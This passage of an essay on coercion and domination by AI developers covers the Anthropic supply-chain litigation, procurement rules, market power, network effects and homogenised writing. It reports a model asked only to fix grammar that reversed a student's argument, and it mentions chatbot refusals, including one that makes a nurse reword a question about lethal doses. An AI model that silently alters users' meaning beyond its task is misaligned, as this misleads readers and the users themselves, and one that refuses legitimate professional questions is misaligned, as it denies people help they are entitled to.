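Anthropic did worse in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which considered the second law and refused on April 8 to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Hegseth had spectacularly overreached.

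The court upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority held that the law doesn't require malice. Henderson dissented because she thought this second law required malice too. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. The court also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. The California court had viewed the evidence about an operation differently. In its account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned one use of Claude, and Amodei then confirmed that the company didn't object to it.

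The majority's reasoning matters for built-in values generally. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't alter the model afterwards. Michael said something similar on March 12. This idea of risk is very broad, since every developer trains its models to behave in some ways and not others. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply-chain risk as well.

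The two courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. majority accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech but found that the Pentagon had made the designation because contract negotiations failed, not because of the statements. The California judge pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for years while giving Anthropic high security clearances, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

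Both rulings stand. A permanent injunction blocks the designation under Section 3252, but the other designation still lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant this one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

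### A seller that declines and a state that penalises

Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Under Wertheimer's test, this would be coercion only if Anthropic had threatened to leave the Pentagon worse off than it ought to be, and the Pentagon had no reasonable choice but to give in. Anthropic instead proposed that the Pentagon either use Claude with two limits or use another supplier.

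The Pentagon had no right to Claude on its own terms, at least without an order under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened but did not issue. Anthropic's limits weren't new, so the company was not making its terms worse. Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time the government cut ties with Anthropic. The proposal therefore fails both parts of the test.

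The verdict would be different if Anthropic had waited until troops depended on Claude in battle and then threatened to switch it off unless the Pentagon changed its policy. Anthropic would then resemble the agent that holds a customer's files until she gives up her report. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation described this kind of danger, but the government later stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model.

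In his ultimatum to Anthropic, Hegseth threatened that the Pentagon would stop buying from it. Any customer may do that, and Anthropic had offered to help. He also threatened that the government would label the company a danger to national security and cut it off from other customers. The California court similarly distinguished the government's contractual power, which it uses to hire and fire suppliers, from its sovereign power. The court held that the government had used sovereign power against Anthropic, partly because the ban reached private business unrelated to the military.

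Whether the second threat would have left Anthropic worse off than it ought to be depends on whether the government was entitled to carry it out. It wasn't if the California court is right, but if the D.C. Circuit is right, one of the designations was lawful. Even on a moralized account, a lawful threat can be coercive, as when a police officer tells a gunman to drop his weapon. Publicly branding a company a security risk and driving away its customers would normally wrong it. On this view, the ultimatum was coercive whichever court is right, and the courts disagree only about whether the government had a good enough reason.

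Anderson would reach the same answer without asking who was in the right, because the government was using power that no supplier has. Anthropic feared that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but it didn't give in, so on Nozick's account the government only attempted to coerce it.

The government had more success with other companies. Many defence contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Claude, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. These companies had no dispute with the Pentagon about surveillance or weapons. If a contractor dropped Claude from its private business for fear of losing military work, it gave in to Hegseth's threat. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic. For a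 contractor that couldn't survive without military work, the threat meets both parts of Wertheimer's test.

### The best case for each side

The government can argue, first, that it depends on its suppliers in a way that ordinary customers do not. Claude was already in use on military systems, and the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove it. Officials can't predict everything a model will refuse to do by examining it. If it refuses during an operation, people may die before anyone can replace it. The war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this as a reason for urgency.

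The government's other argument is about democratic authority. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide what the military does, "not unelected tech executives". A clause allowing all lawful uses leaves the limits to Congress and the courts, whereas Anthropic's terms added limits that no voter had approved. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits, which a general would understandably find intolerable.

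Anthropic can answer that it never claimed authority over military decisions. Amodei said this publicly, and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. It refused to sell its product for two purposes, and it thought the product would perform badly at one of them. Engineers often know better than their customers what a machine can safely do. Its argument about surveillance was more political, because it said the law had not caught up with the technology. But a company may decline work for political reasons, and the government remains free to hire another company that will do it.

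Democratic authority is the government's strongest argument, but it doesn't justify everything the government did. It explains why the Pentagon shouldn't have to accept Anthropic's limits, which the Pentagon could have avoided by changing suppliers, but not why an unrelated business or the Federal Housing Finance Agency should have to stop using Claude. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

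The government's case would be stronger if every capable supplier insisted on the same two limits. The military would then have no alternative, and a handful of companies would in effect be making defence policy. Even then, Congress could pass a law requiring the companies to provide the service, after a public debate in which they could state their objections. Such a law would still be coercive, but it would be much easier to justify than an ultimatum with a three-day deadline.

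### Governments that want different values

The American government has used its purchasing power to influence models' values. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and an honest acknowledgement of uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements in a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to write these principles into their contracts and which documents to request from suppliers.

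As a rule for purchases, this is an offer, because a developer has no right to government contracts and can sell to somebody else if it dislikes the principles. The exception for judgements that users can readily see is also sensible, since it encourages developers to disclose leanings that users might otherwise miss. But the word "intentionally" excludes leanings that a model picks up from its training text without anyone planning them.

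The order also has its own political slant. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and a different president could name something else. If political neutrality is unattainable, as Fisher and colleagues argue, officials have to decide which departures from it they will tolerate. The order may also affect people outside government, because a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions of a model might change the one it sells to everyone, and most users wouldn't know that a procurement rule was the reason.

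The order would be more worrying if the government enforced it the way it enforced its demands on Anthropic. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he ordered agencies to stop using Claude. If a developer believes it could lose private customers as well as a federal contract by refusing to change a model's answers, it may no longer see the government's terms as an offer it can turn down.

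Some critics conclude more generally that alignment methods are also tools for censorship. A technique that trains a model to refuse questions about nerve gas can also train it to refuse questions about a massacre a government wants people to forget. Christiano expected developers to make such choices, but a government that controls the developer can make them itself, as China partly does through its content rules. Better alignment would make this kind of censorship more reliable, because the model would give fewer forbidden answers.

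Abandoning alignment research wouldn't prevent this. Governments can censor a chatbot with filters outside the model, and a developer without alignment methods couldn't reliably stop its model from helping someone make nerve gas. But the argument is a reason not to assume that a model's values are safer with governments than with companies. The Pentagon wanted to remove a company's limits on surveillance, and a less scrupulous company might have agreed to train its model to identify the president's critics. Anyone who thinks an elected government should choose a model's values has to accept that the next government may choose very different ones, and can enforce its choice with penalties no developer could impose.

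## How scale and network effects change the judgement

A man who can claim his benefit only through one assistant has no alternative because a government has closed off the others. A model might also leave people without alternatives by becoming very popular. A critic could therefore argue that a rule against ordering meat is merely odd in a small company's chatbot but coercive in a model that a billion people use.

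The number of users can't by itself make a model's defaults coercive. If a developer threatens nobody by giving one woman a model that won't order steak, it threatens nobody by giving the same model to a billion people. But the number of users can change the circumstances in which each of them chooses. If Zimmerman's trader had bought one bottle of penicillin, there would have been plenty left for everyone else, but he repeated that purchase until nobody else could get any.

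Scale could matter in four ways. The developer may gain market power, so that customers have no alternative. Network effects may keep customers from leaving, because the product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A very common model also affects people who never chose it. Finally, influences that are trivial for each user may add up across a population.

### The owner of the only spring

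In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek, a firm defender of free markets, described a seller who coerces his customers, though he thought such cases were rare. On his definition, a coercer threatens someone with harm to make her actions serve his purposes instead of her own. A seller who names his terms doesn't normally do this. If a famous artist would paint Hayek only for a very high fee, Hayek could go without a portrait, so he thought it would be absurd to call the fee coercive.

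The exception is the owner of a spring in an oasis. People settle there because they expect to buy water at a reasonable price. Then a second spring dries up, and they have to do whatever the owner demands or die of thirst. The artist and the owner of the spring are both monopolists, but only the owner can withhold what Hayek calls an "indispensable supply", something crucial to a person's existence or to preserving what she most values. He also says that one employer among many can't coerce a man by dismissing him, but the manager of a mining town can.

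This condition does not depend on the number of customers. An oasis might have only 30 settlers who all need its water, while a company with a billion customers might sell nothing that any of them needs. Size matters only if the company's growth removes the alternatives, for example because shops and public offices close once most people use an assistant.

Hayek's condition is vaguer than it looks. Hamowy (1981), in *Hamowy’s Critique of Hayek’s Concept of Freedom*, imagines a guest who values her social standing above almost everything. If a host will invite her only if she washes the dishes, he seems to be coercing her by Hayek's standard. Hayek could answer that he means only threats that would move a normal person, but that fits badly with a test based on what each person most values. Hamowy also asks what price for water would be coercive when an oasis has only one seller, and so no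 market price for comparison.

In his last objection, the owner thinks the spring is sacred and won't sell the water at all. The settlers are worse off than before, but the owner isn't making them do anything, so by Hayek's definition he doesn't coerce them. A model's fixed rule looks more like this case than the original one, because the model won't give the forbidden help on any terms and the developer gets nothing out of the user by refusing. On Hayek's account, then, even the only AI service on earth wouldn't coerce anyone by simply refusing, though it might by demanding something in return for its help.

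Hayek's remedy for a dangerous monopoly is to make the owner treat all customers alike. That would stop a developer from closing one user's account over a hostile review, but it wouldn't help someone who objects to a fixed rule that the developer already applies to everyone.

In *Are Markets Coercive?*, a summary of his article of the same name in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, Zwolinski (2026) replaces Hayek's yes-or-no question about coercion with one of degree. He starts from the legal theorist Robert Hale, who argued in 1923 that property is coercive because the state uses force to keep other people off it. Zwolinski objects that, by this reasoning, a person who won't donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. He still accepts that property restricts what people can do, and is willing to call that coercion in a descriptive sense. For him, how much a particular restriction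 matters morally depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain and how directly one person controls another. By these criteria, a company town is seriously coercive, but a competitive market with a decent safety net usually isn't.

A critic of AI companies could use this account without identifying a threat. A developer excludes people from its property whenever its model refuses a request, so every refusal would be coercive in the descriptive sense, as would a shop closing for the night. The critic would still have to show that the lost option was important and hard to replace, and most refusals meet neither condition.

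### How close any AI service comes to owning the spring

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together accounted for more than 84 per cent of the global AI-agent sector in May 2026, BTW Media reports. That is a concentrated market, but it has at least three suppliers. The authority's *Conversational agents* (2026), the notice that opened the inquiry in January, said that this part of the market appeared dynamic and had several operators.

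Even the 84 per cent figure may be less informative than it seems. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers turnover, tokens processed, downloads and web traffic as measures of market share, and concludes that the data are too limited for a full count. For example, web traffic figures leave out firms that run open-weight models on their own servers.

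Figures on how many people already use several assistants are more useful. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users, of whom 82.4 per cent said they used two or more assistants and 52.9 per cent said they used at least three. These people were unusually comfortable with technology, so the share in the whole population is probably lower. Still, it is hard to compare an AI provider to the owner of the only spring in an oasis when about four in five of the users surveyed already use more than one assistant.

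OpenAI has asked British regulators to include ChatGPT among the alternatives to Google that Android phones and the Chrome browser offer their users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants UK regulators to treat ChatGPT as a Google Search alternative*. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so a company can evidently have that many users and still depend on another company to reach more.

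No AI service therefore meets Hayek's condition for the general public. Most people could manage without one, and those who couldn't have several to choose from. The condition is much easier to meet for someone whose employer or government has chosen the model, but then the employer or government controls access to it.

### Network effects in chatbots and social networks

Network effects could keep users from leaving a product even if no company were the only source of something they needed. Social networks are the usual example. If 200 of a woman's friends post their photographs on one network, a rival with better software but none of her friends is of little use to her. This is a direct network effect, because the other users themselves make the product valuable.

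Chatbots mostly lack direct network effects. An assistant plans a week of dinners equally well whether or not the user's friends have accounts. The exception is the workplace, where colleagues may keep shared projects and instructions in one assistant. The survey's finding that people use several assistants is consistent with a weak direct effect but can't prove one, since plenty of people also belong to several social networks.

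Add-ons and integrations create an indirect network effect, because software companies build them for the assistant with the most users, and they then attract more users. This effect is probably stronger for AI, at least among firms. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what a firm would have to rebuild if it changed models, including login credentials, links to other applications, saved prompts and tests tuned to one model's behaviour.

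The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to other software, makes some of this easier to move. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that logins, menus and stored memories still differ between providers, so leaving can become harder even while prices fall. Still, the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek when the saving was large enough.

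A third effect arises if a developer improves its model with data from its users. Each new user then makes the model slightly better for everyone else, and the better model attracts more users. According to *Re-Examining Competition In The Age Of AI* (Shivadass, 2026), the Competition Commission of India warned in 2025 that large amounts of good data may create this kind of self-reinforcing advantage. *The Memory Wars* (2025) predicts that assistants that remember their users will produce a winner-take-all market, in which switching assistants feels like a "cognitive amputation".

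That prediction is an argument without measurements behind it, and it confuses switching costs with network effects. An assistant's notes on a woman's job and children would be just as useful to her if it had no other customers, so losing them is a switching cost. Only what the model learns from other people's conversations is a network effect, and the evidence that this is decisive is weak. Open-weight models have stayed within about four to eight months of the best closed ones, although their developers don't have ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users to learn from. Some may have kept up partly by training on closed models' answers, in which case what the closed models learned from their users has helped their competitors too.

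Still, people change models less readily than the apparent ease of switching would suggest. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined daily usage between January and April 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, and found that demand for established models persisted. The study could not establish whether users saw a quality that tests miss or were just attached to a brand. Its data are also well over a year old and leave out people who use ChatGPT's own app.

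Economists disagree about where network effects and economies of scale will lead. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) finds both at every level of the industry. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) accepts that these effects can lock a market into an inferior technology, as some historians think happened with the QWERTY keyboard, but argues that language models improve too fast for anyone to dominate for long. The record so far favours the second view, though that might change if progress slowed.

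A strong network effect would weaken the exit argument, because a user would lose more by leaving, but it wouldn't amount to a threat. When a woman stays on a social network because her friends are there, mainly her friends' choices keep her there. On Zimmerman's account, the network's owner would be exploiting her position rather than coercing her, unless it had also worked to prevent her from reaching something better, for instance by making it needlessly hard to export her data. The French authority named data portability and unequal technical integration as possible sources of market power, and PPC Land reports that the authority also warned about default placement. However, its opinion is advisory and includes no finding that any company broke the law.

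### People who never chose the model

Someone who gives up AI assistants still reads her colleagues' reports, hotel reviews and letters from her child's school. If a model helped to write them, she may be exposed to its values anyway, and she can't switch to a rival because other people chose the model.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested whether models change the content of such texts. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. But only 27 people used it extensively, and they chose to do so, so people without strong opinions may have left more of the work to the model.

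Their second test avoids this problem. They gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 86 student essays on self-driving cars to revise, along with the feedback a human expert had given the students. The essays were written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions had been small and had gone in various directions, while all three models made larger changes that moved the essays the same way. One student had written that America might not be ready for such cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

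A reader of the corrected essay would get the opposite of the student's view of costs and benefits. Nobody threatened either of them, but the student, unlike the reader, could have checked the result.

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied a case with real consequences, the peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. An earlier analysis had found that models wrote or heavily edited 21 per cent of them. Compared with human reviews, those reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance, and more to whether others could reproduce its results. Their scores were a point higher on average, though reviewers who use models may already be more generous. The people who submitted the papers had no say in whether their reviewers used a model, or which model they used.

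Job applicants can be in the same position, and scale clearly affects their chances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman applies to ten employers, each of which has a 30 per cent chance of rejecting her at the first screening. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If they all use the same model with the same settings, and it always gives the same result for her, the chance is 30 per cent. A prejudice that would have lost her one interview could therefore lose her all ten. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) cites a 2022 paper by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues that discusses this risk as "algorithmic monoculture".

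The rejected applicant has lost something important and has few alternatives, so her case would rank high on Zwolinski's scale. Most other theorists would ask who was trying to make her do what. If the employers only want to save time, nobody is trying to make her do anything, and her complaint is that they excluded her unfairly. But if they let it be known that they used the model to reject union members, they would be threatening her livelihood unless she left the union. The threat would be very hard to escape because the employers share the model.

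### Whether writing and beliefs are becoming more alike

Many experiments have found that writers who use the same model produce more similar work. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers on human–computer interaction, reviews several of them. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more like one another. Padmakumar and He found less variety among essays written with a model's help. The paper also describes an analysis of 880,000 texts, in which models made the writing more uniform and less complex but didn't change the core content. This result gives less reason to worry that models change what writers mean than the self-driving car essays did.

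Showing that whole websites have changed is much harder. Researchers usually convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how closely the lists match. One such study suggested that conservatives on Reddit, but not liberals, began to sound more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026), which the original study's author co-wrote, refutes that finding by showing that the measure mostly reflected how long the comments were. When Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths, the 150-word versions scored as more alike than the ten-word versions, and the gap was eight times the change that the original study had reported.

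The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. The measure registered this as a sudden change of direction. Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. This removed everything the two groups had said but still reproduced 81 per cent of the difference between them. With length properly controlled, the difference disappeared. The groups had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, but this stopped before ChatGPT's release. An apparent convergence among 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, was also an effect of length.

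A rising similarity score on a website therefore doesn't prove that ChatGPT has homogenised public debate, because other things changed over the same years. The experiments avoid this problem by comparing people with and without a model.

Some researchers expect the effect to grow because models and people learn from each other. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes three loops: models train on text that models wrote, alignment training narrows the range of ideas they express, and people pick up the models' vocabulary. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a similar loop for beliefs, in which models learn what people believe, repeat it back to them and learn from the result, until a population settles on beliefs that may be false. Simulations in which language models played the people showed how this could reduce diversity.

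The hypothesis depends on whether people's opinions shift to match the text around them. Suppose 60 per cent of what people write favours some view, and a model always favours it ten points more often than its training text does. If the model writes half of all new text, the share favouring the view in the next round is the average of 60 and 70, or 65 per cent. If people keep their own opinions, the share then rises to 67.5 and 68.75 per cent, and never passes 70. But if people come to favour the view as often as the text around them does, the share rises to 70, then 75, and continues towards 100.

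So the feedback loop keeps growing only if readers adopt the views they read and keep them. Simulations of people can't settle whether they do, and the experiments on individuals are mixed, since one shift in people's values faded within minutes and another lasted two weeks.

### Twelve million people, none of them threatened

Suppose a model has 1.2 billion weekly users and an unstated leaning that moves 1 per cent of them towards some political view. An experiment with 200 people would probably miss an effect that small. But 1 per cent of the users is 12 million people, whose votes could decide a close election in almost any country.

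Human advisers also influence people, but their influences tend to cancel out. Imagine that 1.2 million advisers have 1,000 clients each, and each adviser moves ten of them, either all towards the view or all away from it, at random. Together they also change 12 million minds, but the net shift would typically be about 10 × √1,200,000, or 11,000 people. The single model's net effect is about 1,100 times as large because it moves everyone in the same direction. Competing models wouldn't reduce this effect much if they leaned the same way, as models from different companies often do.

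None of the 12 million users has given in to a threat, and each could have asked for the opposing case. If the developer coerces nobody when it influences one user, it is hard to see which of the 12 million it coerces. A critic who says that it coerces the public as a whole has to explain how anyone can coerce a group without coercing any of its members.

Mill's "moral coercion of public opinion" is the best-known attempt to explain why scale matters. One neighbour who disapproves of a man's religion does him little harm, but if everyone disapproves, he may be unable to find work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Mill believed that the worst effect of laws against unpopular opinions was to strengthen the stigma attached to those opinions. He wrote that social intolerance roots out no opinions but "induces men to disguise them".

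In Mill's case, small acts by many people add up to a heavy penalty for one person. Through the model's leaning, one company has a small effect on each of many people, but a user who keeps her old opinion loses nothing. Mill's argument applies much better to screening. If employers, landlords and banks all used models that marked people down for the same opinion, anyone who held it would have a strong reason to hide it, even if no single rejection mattered much.

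In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), the philosopher G. A. Cohen described ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Anyone who picks it up can open the door and leave, but only one person can get out. Because nobody tries, each of them is free to leave, but the ten aren't free to leave together. Cohen thought that workers under capitalism were in a similar position. Almost any one of them could open a small shop, but there would never be room for all of them to do so.

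Users of a dominant assistant may be in a milder version of that room. Any one of them could switch to a small rival, but if 300 million switched in the same week, the rival wouldn't have enough computers to serve them. Its developer could eventually buy more, but would then have the same reach that made people leave the first assistant. So "You can always switch" is true of each user individually but not of all of them together, at least if they object to one company's values reaching so many people.

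A person who stops using AI will still read text that other people produce with it. She would notice a difference if everyone stopped, but she can't bring that about alone.

Defenders of the developers can accept all of this and still deny that it is coercion. Cohen was writing about unfreedom, and the ten could be unfree without anyone coercing them, just as Zimmerman's man on the beach could be if a storm had left him there. Hayek similarly held that a harm affects someone's freedom no differently from a fire or a flood if it isn't meant to make her serve another person's ends.

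Critics of markets have sometimes accepted this and used a different word. *Freedom and the Invisible Hand* (Franklin-Hall, 2025) explains Waheed Hussain's argument that markets draw people into patterns of activity that bypass their own judgement, which he called potentially "authoritarian". A similar charge would fit the case of the 12 million better than coercion does. The critic would have to stop comparing each of them to the robber's victim, but could still object that no company should be able to move so many people in one direction, whether or not it meant to.

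## Power over users without coercion

Republican political philosophers, whose tradition goes back to ancient Rome and has nothing to do with the American party, think a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in her life, even if he never uses it. They call such power domination. On this view, people can object to what a company is able to do to them, whatever it actually does. Critics who accuse developers of coercion may therefore have a sound complaint, but one about domination.

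### The kindly master

The standard example is a slave whose gentle master lets him do as he likes. If freedom means only that nobody is interfering with you, this slave is free as long as his master leaves him alone. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who did much to revive the republican view of freedom, thinks the slave is not free at all. In an interview with Persuasion, he explained that the Romans considered anyone with a master unfree.

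Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, gives Pettit's three-part definition. One person dominates another to the extent that

1. he is able to interfere with her
2. he can do so "with impunity and at will"
3. the interference would affect some of the choices open to her.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit thinks people can interfere with a choice by removing an option, replacing it or misrepresenting it. For example, if a woman wants to cycle to work, her neighbour could run over her bicycle, slash a tyre so that she has to repair it first, or convince her that only idiots cycle.

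Some interference is harmless. A man who unknowingly takes a woman's favourite seat on the train spoils her plans but does her no injustice, because he wasn't trying to make her choices worse. And an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking the drinks cupboard.

Coercion is something that one person does to another at a particular time, usually by making a threat. Domination is a lasting relation between them, so it requires no threat or other act. A kindly master dominates his slave without coercing him. Coercion without domination seems possible too. In an example from the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slave owner. The robber clearly coerces the owner, but Gädeke regards the robber as the dominated one because the law still treats him as property.

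Domination can also change how people behave. Hamilton describes someone who flatters a bad-tempered partner to avoid an outburst. If the partner has never asked for praise or threatened anything, Nozick's definition of coercion doesn't apply, but the flatterer is hardly free.

### Whether developers have this kind of power

Suppose a woman has used one AI assistant for two years to write her letters, keep her firm's records and think through her quarrels with her sister. It has never refused her anything, and she shares most of its values. To show that its developer dominates her anyway, a critic needs three premises:

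1. The developer can change the model's values at any time.
2. She depends on the model for choices that matter to her.
3. Nothing forces the developer to take her interests into account.

The first premise is true of most commercial chatbots. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's manner by rewriting its system prompt, without new training. The premise is false of a model that a user has downloaded, and of Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not alter once it was running on the Pentagon's systems.

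But changing a model doesn't always interfere with its users' choices. If the developer made the assistant refuse to discuss a user's sister, the developer would be withdrawing help it had itself supplied. A baker who stops making rye bread also leaves his customers with fewer options, and few people would say that he has interfered with them. A critic who calls the refusal interference has to say that it makes the user's choices worse than they should be. That requires a baseline for how good her choices should be, just as the definition of a threat required a baseline.

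Slanted advice avoids this difficulty. If the developer quietly retrained the assistant to exaggerate her sister's faults, the developer would be misrepresenting her options, which is interference whether or not she had a right to the advice. The charge of domination is therefore strongest for tacit leanings, even though they gave the weakest grounds for a charge of coercion. An unplanned leaning isn't interference in Pettit's sense, but the developer's ability to plan one satisfies his first condition.

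The second premise holds more strongly for some users than for others. A person who asks a chatbot for dinner recipes hardly depends on it, and most of the active users surveyed in *Beyond Benchmarks* already had more than one assistant. Someone whose firm keeps its records in one service depends on it a good deal. Pettit's definition allows for degrees of domination, so a developer could dominate the second user considerably and the first hardly at all.

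The third premise overstates the case, because developers want to keep their customers and have to obey the law, including laws against deceiving consumers. But these checks are weakest for values, because users may never notice a small shift in the assistant's advice. OpenAI did bring GPT-4o back for a time after users protested, but a developer can listen to its users and still have power over them, as a kindly master does.

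The argument works for some users and is strongest for those who rely heavily on one hosted model, would find it hard to leave, and could not easily detect a change in its advice.

### Hamilton on digital domination

Hamilton makes a similar argument about the algorithms behind advertising and social media. In one of his examples, a man shopping secretly for an engagement ring has to use a private browser, because otherwise advertisements for rings might appear on his partner's screen. He changes his behaviour to avoid what the algorithm might do, much like a nurse who rewords a question about lethal doses so that a chatbot won't refuse it.

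Hamilton also describes political domination. A company can influence elections in countries whose governments have little control over it, and may change its products faster than regulators can respond. A chatbot with a slight political leaning and 1.2 billion users would give its developer this kind of power even if the developer never used it deliberately.

His claim that users have almost no power over these systems fits social media better than chatbots, though. Social networks select what people see without being asked, while chatbot users can ask for the opposing argument or put the same question to a competing chatbot.

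Hamilton considers a possible objection from Sparks and Jayaram, who argue that algorithms can reduce domination because they have no will of their own. When a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, for example, customers no longer depend on a manager's mood. But Sparks and Jayaram add that customers must be able to challenge the decisions, so that the algorithm does not "simply transmit the will of its creators". A chatbot's fixed rules might likewise protect a benefit claimant from a prejudiced clerk, provided that someone other than the developer can challenge the rules.

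### Rules that users had no part in writing

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), quoted by Steingrüber and Baum, Gabriel and Keeling warn that aligning AI with a given moral scheme "may lead to unjust value imposition or even domination". They reject the idea that AI should simply follow human intentions, or simply be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither approach gives enough guidance or takes seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects, who disagree about what is valuable. They would instead align AI with principles produced by a fair process.

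This develops a position from Gabriel's (2020) *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argued that theorists should look for fair principles, which people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, instead of trying to identify the true moral principles. Even a developer with the correct moral theory would be imposing it on people who reasonably rejected it.

Steingrüber and Baum take "domination" here to mean either authority or coercion. Pettit's sense of the word, a third possibility, would cover a developer that has the power to impose its morality but hasn't yet stopped anyone from doing anything.

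A fair process wouldn't remove that power if the developer could ignore the result or replace it a month later. In *some notes on value alignment*, Bashir makes a related objection to Gabriel's work, which he admires. He thinks it largely leaves aside who controls the process, and that it would succeed in practice if we assumed "relatively benign actors". Republican theorists would object to that assumption, because a slave who does well under a benign master is still under the master's power.

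Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, focuses on who has the right to make the rules. He argues that private companies now govern what people can say and find out, partly through the "constitutions" AI companies write for their models. People judge such rules by the standards they apply to public authorities, and notice that no political community wrote them. Abiri says the rules lack public authorship.

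Abiri's main evidence comes from social media. Meta set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons. He thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary and so help legitimate how a company moderates posts, but they don't justify the company having so much power over public debate in the first place. By the same reasoning, a developer could carefully explain every rule in its model's constitution without showing that anyone had asked it to write one.

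Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that whoever exercises it does so rightfully. Legitimacy in this sense is different from freedom from domination. If a billion users were happy for OpenAI to write the rules, its power would be legitimate, but Pettit would still say that it dominated those who depended on it.

It is also debatable how much of a role the public needs in writing a chatbot's default values. People don't generally expect the public to write a newspaper's editorial policy. The case for public involvement is stronger for an assistant that people must use to claim a benefit, or one so widely used that most people's information passes through it.

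### Taylor's republican case for markets

Robert Taylor, a political theorist, accepts Pettit's ideal but thinks markets can do much to achieve it. In *Exit Left*, he argues that people's best protection against abusive spouses, tyrannical bosses and corrupt politicians is the ability to leave them. This ability also makes their complaints more effective, because someone who might leave is harder to ignore.

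In *Commercial Republicanism*, an essay for the Niskanen Center, Taylor finds a precedent in Adam Smith, quoting Smith's remark that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them". A user who divides her work among three assistants is in a somewhat similar position.

The possibility of exit can limit a developer's power even if nobody leaves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer charges N subscribers $20 a month each, and an advertiser offers it another $1 a month per subscriber to slant the model's advice. If L subscribers would leave in response, and we ignore the cost of serving them, the slant pays only if

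21(N − L) > 20N, so L/N < 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent.

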